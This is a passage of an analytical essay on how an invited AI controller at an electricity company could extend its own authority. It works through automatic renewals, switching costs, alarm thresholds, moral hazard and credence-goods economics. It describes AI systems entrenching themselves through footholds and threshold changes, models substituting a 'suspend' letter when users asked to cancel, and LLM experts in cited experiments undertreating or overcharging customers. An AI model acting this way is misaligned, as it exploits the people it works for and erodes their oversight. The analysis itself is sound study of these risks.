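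Wang and colleagues count this among their 44 cases of overextended authority, in which a permission can remain in force after the circumstances that justified it have ended. In 28 of these cases, the agent did most of the work without a person involved at each step.

### From one renewal to a standing invitation

An automatic renewal can extend a permission in much the same way, except that the host has agreed to it. Suppose the electricity company invites the controller to help with a single storm. The next storm arrives at three in the morning, when nobody wants to fill in a form, so afterwards the company asks for two weeks of cover at a time. It later extends this to a month, and a manager confirms each renewal by replying to a reminder. After five months, she agrees that the cover will continue unless she objects. The following year she moves to another department, and the cover continues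 because nobody reads the inbox where the reminders arrive.

The controller can now enter repeatedly without a new invitation. Someone with the proper authority agreed to every step, and each step saved a little trouble. But the company never considered whether it wanted the controller to have permanent access. If someone had proposed that before the first storm, the company might well have refused.

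Because of the renewal, nobody has to ask any more, since doing nothing now counts as a request. To end the arrangement, someone has to notice it, find out how to stop it and explain why. If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody does this, an arrangement that the company no longer wants will last another ten months on average. Under the original rule, it would have ended as soon as nobody asked.

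There is a good case for automatic renewal when the company needs the cover. If someone has to renew it every month, it will sooner or later lapse because a manager is on holiday, possibly just before a storm. Automatic renewal can instead keep the controller in place after the need has passed, but for an electricity company an accidental gap could be the worse mistake. However, request-gated authority was supposed to mean that the controller leaves if nobody acts, and under automatic renewal it stays.

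Cancelling could also go wrong if the company asks the controller to write the cancellation letter. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested a similar situation with 360 people in a role-played investment. Each participant worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending a start-up to other investors. After a setback, the participants decided to withdraw their own money and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, it wrote one that only suspended the investment.

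Of those 60 people, 45 sent the letter, including 11 who still said they intended to cancel. The other 34 did not give cancellation as their final intention, so the letter may have changed some of their minds. The researcher had scripted the assistant's replies and the money was imaginary, so the experiment shows that people can miss or accept such a substitution, but not how often an assistant would make one.

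Yang also tested six real models. Each spent ten turns helping a founder prepare to take a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses provided an email saying the company would stay private. Another 36 announced a pause or delay instead, and 45 did not provide the email.

In a separate scenario about rehiring an employee, the models provided the document in 197 of 270 attempts after a long conversation that had favored the opposite decision. Yang gave five of the models the same requests without the conversation, and they complied every time. The conversation had evidently made the models less willing to help the user change direction. None of the tests involved a model's own contract, but a controller that had spent months helping a company to rely on it would have this kind of history.

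### Switching costs and path dependence

Even a company that notices the standing invitation may keep it because of what economists call switching costs, the one-off costs of moving to another supplier or way of working. Customers are locked in when these costs outweigh what they would gain by moving, even if they would not choose the same supplier when starting from scratch. The supplier can then charge more or do slightly worse work without losing them.

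The controller's fault records are an example of how a switching cost can grow. Suppose converting each week of records into a readable format would take the staff 20 hours, and readable records would save the operators 30 hours a month. After four weeks, conversion would take 80 hours, which would be recovered in under three months. After the full 20 weeks, it would take 400 hours, and recovering them would take more than 13 months. A manager with an annual budget would approve the first conversion and probably refuse the second, although the records are equally inconvenient in both cases. Lost skill adds to the switching cost, because operators have to relearn the work before they can manage without the controller.

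The company's position is path-dependent, meaning it depends on the order of past events as well as on present needs. With the QWERTY keyboard, the usual example, typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY typewriters, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. A system's survival therefore doesn't prove that people would choose it today. Path dependence doesn't prove that they are stuck with a bad choice either, and economists still argue about whether any rival to QWERTY was much better.

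Two electricity companies with the same faults and equally skilled operators could therefore make very different numbers of requests to the controller. One might have converted its records after four weeks because an engineer happened to complain about them. The other might have waited until the visit was over, after which every further call to the controller added to the backlog of records to convert.

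### When a better workflow is worth keeping

A company that reversed all of the controller's changes would lose much of the benefit of the intervention. The old form may have been slow and confusing, and some of the old approvals may have been pointless. The company therefore needs to distinguish improvements from footholds, although one change can be both.

An improvement helps the company restore power no matter who does the repair. If the controller added questions to the incident form about which breaker tripped and what the operator had already tried, the answers would help a colleague or another contractor as much as they would help the controller. The controller's name in the box only helps to bring the controller back, so the company can clear the box and keep the questions.

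A useful test is whether the company would keep a change if it knew the controller could never return. It would keep better questions and a readable fault history, but not records that only the controller can easily read or a contract that renews automatically.

The test is too strict for a quick way of reaching the controller, which might be excellent while the controller can return, even though it would be worthless otherwise. To judge such a shortcut, the company has to compare the time it saves with the extra requests it brings. During a major power cut, the 35 minutes saved by the new form and the missing approval could matter to thousands of customers, and the company might reasonably keep the shortcut for emergencies like that. For a routine fault that its operators can fix themselves, the 35 minutes mainly affect whether they or the controller do the work.

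## What do changed alarm thresholds do to the number of requests?

An alarm threshold affects how often operators think something is wrong, so it matters before the incident form and the manager's approval, which matter once an operator has a fault to deal with. If the controller changed one number in a settings file during its visit, the electricity company might ask for help far more or far less often, even with the same operators and the same 100 faults a month.

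### Why every threshold makes mistakes

A transformer with failing insulation usually runs hot, but a healthy one can also run hot on a summer afternoon, and a failing one may look normal on a cold night. Because the temperature readings overlap, no alarm threshold can catch every fault without also flagging some healthy transformers.

Signal detection theory distinguishes how far apart the healthy and faulty readings are, which depends on the equipment and the sensors, from where to put the threshold, which is a choice.

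Suppose the company's sensors send 10,000 readings a month, of which 100 come from faults. On a convenient scale, healthy readings average 0 and faulty ones average 2. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of readings lie within 1 of their average. An alarm sounds whenever a reading exceeds the threshold t, which gives

faults caught = 100 × (share of a bell curve above t − 2)

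false alarms = 9,900 × (share of a bell curve above t)

At a threshold of 2.0, half of the 100 faulty readings and 2.3% of the healthy ones set off an alarm. The company learns of the other 50 faults later, for instance when a customer phones.

| Threshold | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 69 | 31 | 661 | 9% |
| 2.0 | 50 | 50 | 225 | 18% |
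| 2.5 | 31 | 69 | 61 | 33% |

Most alarms are false at each of these thresholds, although almost 98% of healthy readings trigger no alarm at 2.0. This is because healthy readings outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1. People tend to overlook this imbalance, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security, calls it a fundamental obstacle to sorting alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security centre that received at least 24,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks.

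Better sensors can reduce both missed faults and false alarms. If new sensors raised the average faulty reading from 2 to 3, a threshold of 2.5 would catch 69 faults with 61 false alarms. Catching 69 faults with the old sensors would produce 661 false alarms. A controller could therefore show more faults caught without more false alarms if it had improved the company's monitoring, but not if it had only moved the threshold.

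### More requests with nothing newly broken

Suppose the company's 20 requests a month all begin with an alarm, and its operators can't easily tell which alarms are real. They refer about 7% of the 275 alarms they get at a threshold of 2.0. If the controller lowers the threshold to 1.5, they get about 730 alarms. If they refer the same share, the company makes about 53 requests a month.

About five of those 53 requests would concern a real fault, compared with about four of the original 20. The company would pay for 33 more calls to have one or two more faults repaired.

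The result depends heavily on the assumption that operators refer a fixed share of alarms. If they could recognise false alarms before calling, they would refer only real faults, as in the earlier calculations about lost skill. Requests would then rise from 20 to 28, and all eight extra requests would be for faults that the old threshold missed. Operators who have lost some skill at reading the screens probably come closer to referring a fixed share of alarms, so the same threshold change could produce more requests after skill loss.

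A threshold of about 1.26 would be enough to bring requests to 80 at the fixed share, even without lost skills or a changed form. Such a small change could therefore account for the rise, but other evidence is needed to establish whether it did and how much each possible cause contributed.

Alarms in real use can be just as sensitive to small changes. In *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency*, Van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues (2025) used a year of home blood pressure readings from 174 patients of a Rotterdam hospital to calculate how many alerts nurses would have received under other limits. With the same readings, raising the limit for the lower blood pressure figure from 105 to 110 would have removed 47% of its alerts, and raising the limit for the upper figure from 170 to 180 would have removed 54%.

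### Faults that stay hidden until they are large

Raising the threshold has the opposite effect at first. At 2.5 the company gets about 92 alarms, and the fixed share produces only seven requests. But the alarms now miss 69 faults a month instead of 50, so the drop in requests doesn't show that the visit made the company more independent, though a manager might conclude that it did.

Suppose a routine request uses three hours of the controller's time, and a tenth of the 19 newly hidden faults grow until each needs a 40-hour rescue. The company would then make about nine requests a month instead of 20, but use about 100 hours of the controller's time instead of 60. Someone who counted only requests would think the company's reliance on the controller had halved.

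The hidden faults could include damage from the intervention itself. Suppose the controller rerouted power during its visit and left one transformer slightly overloaded, so its reading rises from 0 by 0.1 a week. Ignoring random variation, an alarm set at 2.0 would sound after 20 weeks and one set at 2.5 after 25. Five more weeks of overheating could make the damage too severe for the operators to repair. The delay also makes it harder to connect the damage with the visit.

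A penalty for each request would give the controller a reason to raise the alarm threshold, but an operator tired of false alarms might also raise it.

### What too many alarms do to the people who hear them

Hospital research suggests that people respond more slowly to alarms, or stop responding, after hearing too many that didn't matter. This tendency is called alarm fatigue. The calculations so far don't account for it, since they assume that people respond to the 700th alarm of the month as they did to the first.

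*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports that monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but each bed still produced 187 audible alarms a day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

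Some of the excess alarms came from the hospital's own settings. The manufacturer had set the monitors to display a silent message for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, and the hospital had changed this to a beep. Patients who were constantly in atrial fibrillation then became one of the main sources of these alarms. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding the alarm only when atrial fibrillation starts or stops.

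Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to find out whether so many alarms change what nurses do (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*). They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and either led to treatment or a bedside consultation or should have. By this standard, 87.1% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care and 99.0% of those on an ordinary ward were not actionable.

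The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that went off while no clinician was in the room. They compared the nurse's response time with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
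| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

The typical response became ten times slower in intensive care but hardly changed on the ward. The slowest responses on the ward did become much slower.

The study can't show that the earlier alarms caused the delays. It was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were, and only 27 of the intensive care alarms fell into the highest group. A nurse may also have had good reasons to discount alarms from a child she had just examined. A review, *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, cites a study in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. However, *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that nobody has established how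 strongly the number of alarms drives fatigue, and that there is no agreed way to measure it.

There is less evidence from industrial control rooms, but it supports the same conclusion. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises the UK Health and Safety Executive's investigation of the 1994 explosion there. Two of its findings were that an excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and that nobody had assessed the consequences of a modification to the plant. One lesson the Institution of Chemical Engineers drew is that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor.

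Fatigue could make operators find fewer faults at a lower threshold. Suppose the electricity company's operators have time to check 275 alarms a month, which was every alarm they got at a threshold of 2.0. At 1.5, they can check only 275 of about 730. If they choose at random, they will find about 26 of the 69 faults that set off an alarm, down from 50 at 2.0.

An operator who can't keep up with alarms can ask the controller to sort through them, whereas a nurse in the same position has few people to pass them to. The request would be reasonable, and the controller might well find faults that would otherwise go unchecked, but its own setting would have created the backlog.

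### How the meaning of normal drifts

Lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.5 overnight would probably attract attention, but lowering it in ten monthly steps of 0.05 might not. Requests would rise from 20 to about 22 in the first month and by roughly a tenth each month after that. Someone who compared each month with the last would never see a large jump, though requests would reach 53 by the tenth month.

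Some systems also recalculate what is normal from recent readings. Suppose the company sets its threshold at 2 above the average healthy reading and updates that average every month. If the whole network gradually runs hotter and the average rises from 0 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 2.0 to 2.5. The warmer equipment would have set off 661 alarms a month under the old threshold, and someone would have asked why. It sets off only 225 under the new one, the same number as before the network warmed. The alarms now catch 31 of the faults whose readings still average 2, instead of 50.

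People's idea of normal can also shift. Drew and colleagues describe how intensive care staff come to accept background alarm noise as part of their ordinary working environment. An operator who joined the electricity company after the visit would not remember a month with only 275 alarms.

The most detailed evidence on how such changes accumulate comes from computer security. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting intrusions. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion so that it ignores some harmless program or account. Across 8,234 revisions, they added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in place three years later.

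Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest, but did not test, that exclusions stay in place because nothing prompts anyone to reconsider them. People usually review a rule because it has gone off, and an exclusion stops it from going off in the excluded cases. The timing of withdrawals fits this explanation, since about three-quarters came within a year and almost none after two. Maintainers were also no quicker to withdraw an exclusion when the rule was the only one covering a particular kind of attack, although there were only 71 such exclusions.

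In one public rule, a maintainer excluded everything in the folders where Windows keeps installed programs. According to a comment beside the exclusion, each organisation was supposed to replace the folder name with the exact applications it used. The exclusion was still unchanged in the public rule three and a half years later.

The study covers a shared collection, not any organisation's own settings, and it doesn't show which exclusions were mistakes. Most were probably sensible when someone added them. The study still suggests that a raised threshold will last longer than a lowered one, because operators have a daily reason to complain about too many alarms but don't complain about alarms that never sound.

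### Good reasons to retune an alarm

An invited controller would be doing poor work if it found badly set alarms and left them alone. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of all blood oxygen readings from 49 premature babies in a Kenyan newborn unit fell outside the default alarm limits. Most of these were above the upper limit of 96%. The study protocol recommended switching that limit off for babies not receiving extra oxygen, but staff did not do so consistently.

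Fitting alarm limits to individual patients can reduce the number of alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine studies and cites one in which adjusting heart and breathing limits by about 15% cut nonactionable alarms by up to 43%. In another study, alarms increased after staff fitted the limits to each patient. Few of the studies measured whether patients did better, so fewer alarms alone can't count as success.

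For the electricity company, the right threshold depends on how common faults are and how much each mistake costs. Let n be the number of healthy readings for every faulty one, and let k be the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed fault. In this example, the threshold with the lowest total cost is

t = 1 + ½ ln(n / k)

With n at 99, a threshold of 2.0 is best if k is about 13. If winter storms double the number of faults, n falls to 49 and the best threshold falls to about 1.65. If instead the company connects a hospital and considers a missed fault as bad as 36 false alarms, the best threshold is 1.5.

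So the controller's change to 1.5 could be exactly right, or it could be a foothold that the controller justifies by claiming that k is 36. The company should choose k itself, because false alarms burden the company but may get the controller invited back.

The company can also decide in advance how many alarms it will accept. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes this for a new warning system in intensive care. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, which makes 120 scores. If the staff will tolerate two alerts a day, the system may raise an alert for at most 1.7% of those scores. The unit would agree on that limit before anyone trained the model, so nobody could choose a threshold afterwards to make the results look good.

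A limit on the share of false alarms is easier to get wrong. *The effect of an IoT-based intelligent infusion monitoring system* describes a plan for hospital drips in which staff would adjust any type of alarm that was false more than 30% of the time for two months in a row. That rule may suit drips, but on the electricity network it would raise the threshold to about 3.4, where the alarms would catch only eight faults in 100.

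### A record that lets a successor judge the change

Someone who takes over the alarms two years later will see that the threshold is 1.5 but won't be able to tell from the setting whether that is right. According to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, removing an exclusion requires knowing what it was for, whether the reason still applies, and whether anything now depends on it. Maintainers sometimes recorded the reason, but in the examples the researchers give, nobody recorded when to review it.

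A useful entry for the electricity company might say that on 3 March the controller proposed lowering the transformer alarm threshold from 2.0 to 1.5, and that a named engineer approved it. The reason was that a new hospital had no backup generator. The engineer expected the change to catch about 19 more faults and cause 436 more false alarms a month. She thought this was worthwhile because she considered one missed fault as bad as 36 false alarms. The company would review the change on 1 September, or restore the old threshold as soon as the hospital had a generator.

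Her successor could check each part of this. If the hospital now has a generator, the reason no longer applies. If the company is getting 1,200 false alarms a month, the forecast was wrong or something else has changed. Someone other than the controller should give the approval, much as nurses in the hospital Bonafide and colleagues studied needed a physician's order to change a monitor's limits.

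The record has to include individual values as well as the list of rules. In 31% of the cases where SigmaHQ's maintainers narrowed a rule, they only added an item to an existing list, so a comparison of the rules' structure would have shown no change. The company also needs to keep the readings that set off no alarm, because nobody can replay the old data under the old threshold without them.

The review date matters most when the company has raised a threshold. The company will notice the extra alarms if it lowers a threshold too far, but if it raises one too far, it may not find out until there is a power cut. Van Steenkiste and colleagues recommend reassessing every adjustment periodically to make sure that staff aren't missing important events.

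## How can an intervention give people reasons to ask again?

Even if the electricity company restored its old alarm settings and incident form, and its operators recovered their skills, it might ask for more help than it used to. During the visit, the company may have learned that help always comes, and its managers may have learned that nobody criticises them for calling. The controller may also have told the company which faults needed the controller's attention, in which case the company would have been relying on the provider of the help to judge how much it needed.

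### Why pay for a standby crew if help always comes?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of any resulting loss. A driver insured against theft, for example, may not bother to look for a safer street to park on.

The economist James Buchanan described a related problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. A Samaritan wants to help people in need, but people who can count on help have less reason to avoid needing it.

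Suppose the electricity company can keep a standby crew and a store of spare parts for $5,000 a month. With them, the chance falls from 30% to 10% each month that a fault grows into an emergency the company can't handle. An emergency costs the company $40,000 if nobody helps and $10,000 if the controller does. Each rescue costs the controller's developer $25,000, which the developer doesn't charge to the company. The table shows average monthly costs.

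| | Company keeps the crew | Company lets the crew go |
|---|---|---|
| Controller never comes | Company $9,000, developer $0 | Company $12,000, developer $0 |
| Controller always comes | Company $6,000, developer $2,500 | Company $3,000, developer $7,500 |

Keeping the crew saves the company $3,000 a month if the controller never comes. If the controller always comes, the company instead saves $3,000 a month by letting the crew go, but it then needs rescuing three times as often. Together, the company and the developer then lose $10,500 a month, compared with $9,000 if the controller never came and the company kept its crew.

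If the controller cares about the total cost to the developer and the company, the developer can't credibly threaten not to rescue a company that has let its crew go. Once an emergency has started, a rescue costs the two of them $35,000 and doing nothing costs $40,000, so the controller will come, and the company knows it. Buchanan called this the active dilemma, in which the Samaritan prefers to help whatever the other person does. In his passive version, the Samaritan would rather not help people who are looking after themselves, but will help them if they stop.

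Economists usually cite the dilemma as a warning about what help does to its recipients. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, an article on the economics site ProMarket, argues that Buchanan was also writing about the helper's courage. In its account, altruism alone doesn't explain the dilemma, because the Samaritan must also dislike helping someone who gives nothing back. A controller without that dislike would feel no dilemma and would keep coming, but the crew would still be gone.

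Charging for rescues can change whether the company keeps its crew. The crew costs $5,000 a month and prevents an emergency every five months on average, so it is worth keeping only if an emergency costs the company more than $25,000. The company would therefore keep it if the developer charged more than $15,000 for each rescue. If rescues are free or cheap for an introductory period, the company may let its crew go, and when the price rises it will have to train a new one before it can manage alone.

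Letting the crew go is sometimes the right choice. If a rescue cost the developer only $10,000, each emergency would cost $20,000 in total, and spending $25,000 to prevent one would be wasteful.

A government that expects foreign aid to rescue it after a disaster has less reason to pay for flood defences, and economists have tried to measure this effect. An analysis of 5,089 major natural disasters in 81 developing countries concluded that past aid had weakened governments' incentives to protect their people. This is hard to establish because aid can also pay for flood defences. Countries that receive a lot of aid also tend to be poorer, so they might have been badly prepared without it. Researchers also can't observe how much aid a government expected, only how much it received.

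In the electricity company's case, moral hazard could have left the company less ready to repair faults, but it can't have caused more of them, since there are still 100 a month.

### Credit for calling and blame for not calling

The person who decides whether to call for help often doesn't pay for it. The operator in the earlier example has an 85% chance of fixing a fault alone. Working alone takes two and a half hours on average, and calling is as much trouble as three hours of work. If failing without having called also brings a reprimand that feels as bad as another five hours of work, then working alone is as bad as 1 + 0.15 × 15 = 3.25 hours of work on average, so the operator calls.

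With a 95% chance of success, the reprimand would have to feel as bad as 30 hours of work, but a reprimand that might prevent a promotion could easily be that bad. Praise for calling early has a similar effect. If the operator values the credit as much as an hour of work, calling feels as bad as two hours of work instead of three.

An invited intervention can create this blame without anyone changing a rule. Before the intervention, an operator who tried a repair and failed had done what the company expected. Afterwards, everyone knows that the controller might have prevented the power cut, and reviewers first ask why nobody called it. The company is less likely to question an unnecessary call, because it never finds out that the operator would have succeeded alone.

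The company may have good reason to encourage early calls, especially if its operators used to struggle for hours before admitting they were stuck. But judging only one kind of mistake causes problems.

### Services whose need the buyer can't judge

So far, the company has known when it needed help. If the controller also diagnoses the faults, the company may not know whether it needed help, even after the repair. Economists call a good or service a credence good if an expert seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often can't tell afterwards whether the seller supplied the right thing.

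*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses the example of a car with a leaking cooler. A mechanic undertreats by replacing only the gasket when the car needs a new cooler, overtreats by fitting a new cooler when a gasket would have been enough, and overcharges by replacing the gasket but billing for a new cooler.

The car's owner will discover undertreatment when the cooler leaks again. Overtreatment and overcharging are harder to detect because the car runs just as well as after an honest repair. Similarly, if the controller recommended replacing a transformer and the new one worked, the electricity company couldn't tell whether the old one would have lasted another ten years.

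### When prices keep an expert honest

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out conditions under which the market keeps experts honest without further help. Customers must be equally likely to have a serious problem and must value a solution equally. A customer who accepts a diagnosis must also accept treatment from the same expert. There must also be either liability, so that the expert can't leave a serious problem unsolved, or verifiability, so that the expert can't bill for a treatment other than the one provided.

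Suppose a cheap repair costs a mechanic 2 and an expensive one costs 6. Half the cars need the expensive repair, and a working car is worth 10 to its owner. Customers can check which repair they got, so the mechanic can't do the cheap one and bill for the expensive one, but they can't tell which one they needed. The mechanic's behaviour then depends on each repair's mark-up, which is its price minus its cost.

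| Prices (cheap, expensive) | Mark-ups | What the mechanic does | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 1, 1 | Makes the right repair | 5 |
| 4, 7 | 2, 1 | Always makes the cheap repair | 1 |
| 3, 8 | 1, 2 | Always makes the expensive repair | 2 |

With equal mark-ups, the mechanic earns the same from either repair and has no reason to lie. Customers who understand this will choose mechanics with equal mark-ups, so competition pushes other mechanics to adopt them. If there is liability but no verifiability, the mechanic has to fix the car but can always bill for the expensive repair. Prices then tend towards a single charge for any repair.

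This result depends on customers knowing what each repair costs the expert, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption. A company is unlikely to know what a controller's work costs its developer. The result also assumes that an expert with nothing to gain from either treatment will choose the right one.

The model covers only one visit, but an expert who hopes for another may have a reason to do less. *Doing Less for More* (2025) studies undertreatment when the same customer may come back and finding another expert is costly. In its model, better diagnostic ability and more capacity can make an expert more likely to undertreat deliberately, and a highly capable controller might have plenty of both.

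Undertreatment is still risky for the expert because customers can notice it. In the experiment reported in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024), undertreated customers often switched experts in the next round, while overtreatment had little or no effect on customers' choices. A controller that wanted more invitations would therefore risk less by doing unnecessary work than by leaving work unfinished.

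### The dentist with nothing to do

Economists use the term supplier-induced demand for services that people buy on the seller's recommendation but would not have wanted if they had known what the seller knew. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, tested for it by sending one patient to 180 dentists in Switzerland. He had a small patch of decay, confined to the enamel, that didn't need a filling according to Swiss guidelines and four dentists advising the researchers.

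Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended unnecessary treatment. The 2017 working-paper version reports an average cost estimate of 535 Swiss francs for it. The dentists proposed between one and six fillings each, across 13 different teeth. Telling a dentist that the patient had also sent his X-ray to an online service for another opinion made no significant difference.

Dentists with more free time were more likely to recommend treatment. The chance of an unnecessary recommendation fell by more than a percentage point for each extra day that a patient had to wait for the next appointment. This fits with experts creating work when they are short of it. However, dentists with few appointments may just be worse dentists, and the disagreement about which teeth to fill suggests that some recommendations were honest mistakes. If idle capacity is the cause, an AI controller could be a difficult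 case, because a developer with spare computing power can always run another copy.

Researchers have argued for decades about how much demand doctors create. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite an early finding that 10% more surgeons per head was associated with about 3% more operations, but surgeons may also prefer to work where more people need them. Some later research found no link between the number of doctors and the amount of treatment. Gottschalk and colleagues found no significant link for dentists either, and argue that the number of dentists in an area is a poor guide to how busy each one is.

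When an insurer pays, moral hazard can affect the seller as well as the buyer. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an Austrian experiment in which computer repair shops behaved less honestly when they knew that an insurer would cover the bill, mostly by charging for too many hours. Similarly, if the electricity company's head office pays for the control room's calls, neither the operator nor the controller has much reason to limit them.

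The dentists' figure gives a rough idea of how much unnecessary follow-ups could increase the company's requests. If the controller recommended one after 28% of visits, including follow-up visits, and the company requested each one, the original 20 requests a month would become 20 / (1 − 0.28), or about 28. To reach 80 this way, the controller would have to recommend a follow-up after 75% of visits.

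### Language models as the experts

Economists have recently put language models in the expert's role. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, in a market with four experts and four customers. The costs were the same as in the mechanic example, and a customer who stayed out of the market received 1.6. Each market lasted one round, so no expert could gain from a good reputation.

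Erlei first had Claude play all eight parts and varied the experts' objective. Experts told to maximise their own payoff cheated whenever they could, and those given no objective were also mostly dishonest. Telling experts to maximise the combined payoff, or to care only about fairness, made them much more honest. Customers always approached an expert when experts were liable. Without liability they never did, even when the experts were honest, because they couldn't see the experts' objective and expected them to cheat.

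Erlei then recruited people as customers and compared human experts to Claude, which was instructed to maximise the expert's earnings. The table shows the share of the possible income that each market produced.

| Rule | Human experts | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Neither liability nor verifiability | 61% | 37–38% |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39–43% |
| Liability | 84% | 83–84% |

The ranges cover three versions of Claude that had seen different examples of earlier markets. Liability closed the gap because it forced Claude to solve the problem, but it didn't guarantee a fair price. When Claude had seen no examples, it left four customers with a total of 7.6, compared with 10.1 under human experts, and earned more than twice as much as the experts.

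Verifiability did not keep Claude honest. After seeing how people had priced their services, Claude charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices have equal mark-ups, so by Dulleck and Kerschbamer's reasoning Claude should have been honest. People trusted these prices about as often as they trusted a human expert, but Claude gave everyone the cheap treatment. On average, each group of four customers earned 4.8 in total, less than the 6.4 they would have earned by staying out.

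A customer in a one-round market can't return to an expert who has cheated them. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) addressed this with 16-round markets where GPT-5.1 played both experts and customers. They compared the results with a human experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. The table shows how often experts undertreated serious problems, or intended to, when customers couldn't recognise individual experts from one round to the next.

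| Expert | No rule | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 6% | 3% |

Whether the models look worse than people depends on the human sample. Only 15–20% of the human experts in Erlei's one-round markets overcharged, and about 30% intended to cheat at least one customer in some way. The earlier human experiment found much more cheating. In both studies, though, the objective affected the models' behavior far more than verifiability did.

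The customers' behaviour is just as relevant to request-gated authority, because they freely kept requesting a service that left them worse off. Erlei and Meub also ran markets in which customers could recognise an expert who had cheated them. When experts maximised their own payoff and no rule restrained them, almost all customers still approached an expert from the fourth round onwards, because prices had fallen. Over 16 rounds, four customers together earned $55 on average, but would have earned $102 by staying out.

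These customers were language models too, and a company might learn faster than they did. The models were also shown payoffs for a "Player A" and told to find a strategy, which may have encouraged them to play a selfish character. The results therefore don't show how often a model would cheat when repairing a real electricity network.

### Does it help if the AI doesn't want money?

An AI controller may have no use for money, but this removes the problem only if it has no other reason to prefer one treatment. *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck, 2016) found that equal mark-ups often fail in experiments, and suggests that this is because sellers differ in how much they care about other people's payoffs. A human seller who enjoys helping customers, or resents their doing better, may still prefer one treatment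 when both earn the same profit.

A controller that valued influence or usage would have a similar preference. Suppose it earns a mark-up of 1 on either repair, but the expensive repair gives it ten more hours inside the company, each worth 0.1 to it. The controller would gain 1 more from the expensive repair, so it would recommend that repair even when the cheap one was enough. To remove this preference, the company would have to know how much the controller valued its time there, which it couldn't learn from a price list.

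Even a harmless goal like solving the problem can lead to overtreatment. Suppose the controller diagnoses a minor fault, but one in ten such faults is actually serious, so the cheap repair works 90% of the time, while the expensive one always works. A controller that counts only successful repairs will always choose the expensive one. At the prices in the mechanic example, the company would spend an extra 4 to gain an average of 1.

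Giving the controller kinder objectives prevents only some kinds of cheating. When Erlei told Claude to maximise the combined payoff under liability, Claude overcharged 92% of the time, because overcharging moves money from customer to expert without changing the total. With the fairness objective, it charged the honest price 98% of the time, but under verifiability it still undertreated about half of the customers with serious problems.

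Telling customers an AI's objective can help. In another experiment, Erlei let human experts hand their decisions to Claude and choose its objective. With neither liability nor verifiability, revealing that choice to customers raised the share of possible income from 52% to 74%, and customers moved away from selfish experts. But this worked because Claude's instructions largely determined what it did. Krueger's myopic learners show that training can produce behaviour that the stated objective was supposed to rule out, and a host could not learn of that behaviour from being told the objective.

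An adviser with nothing to sell can also give one-sided advice. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China, where patients were randomly offered a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but when it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time.

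Only 17% of the patients with access used it, but across the whole group, access lowered the chance of a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the chance of a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. The changes occurred mostly among doctors who said they were open to patients' suggestions.

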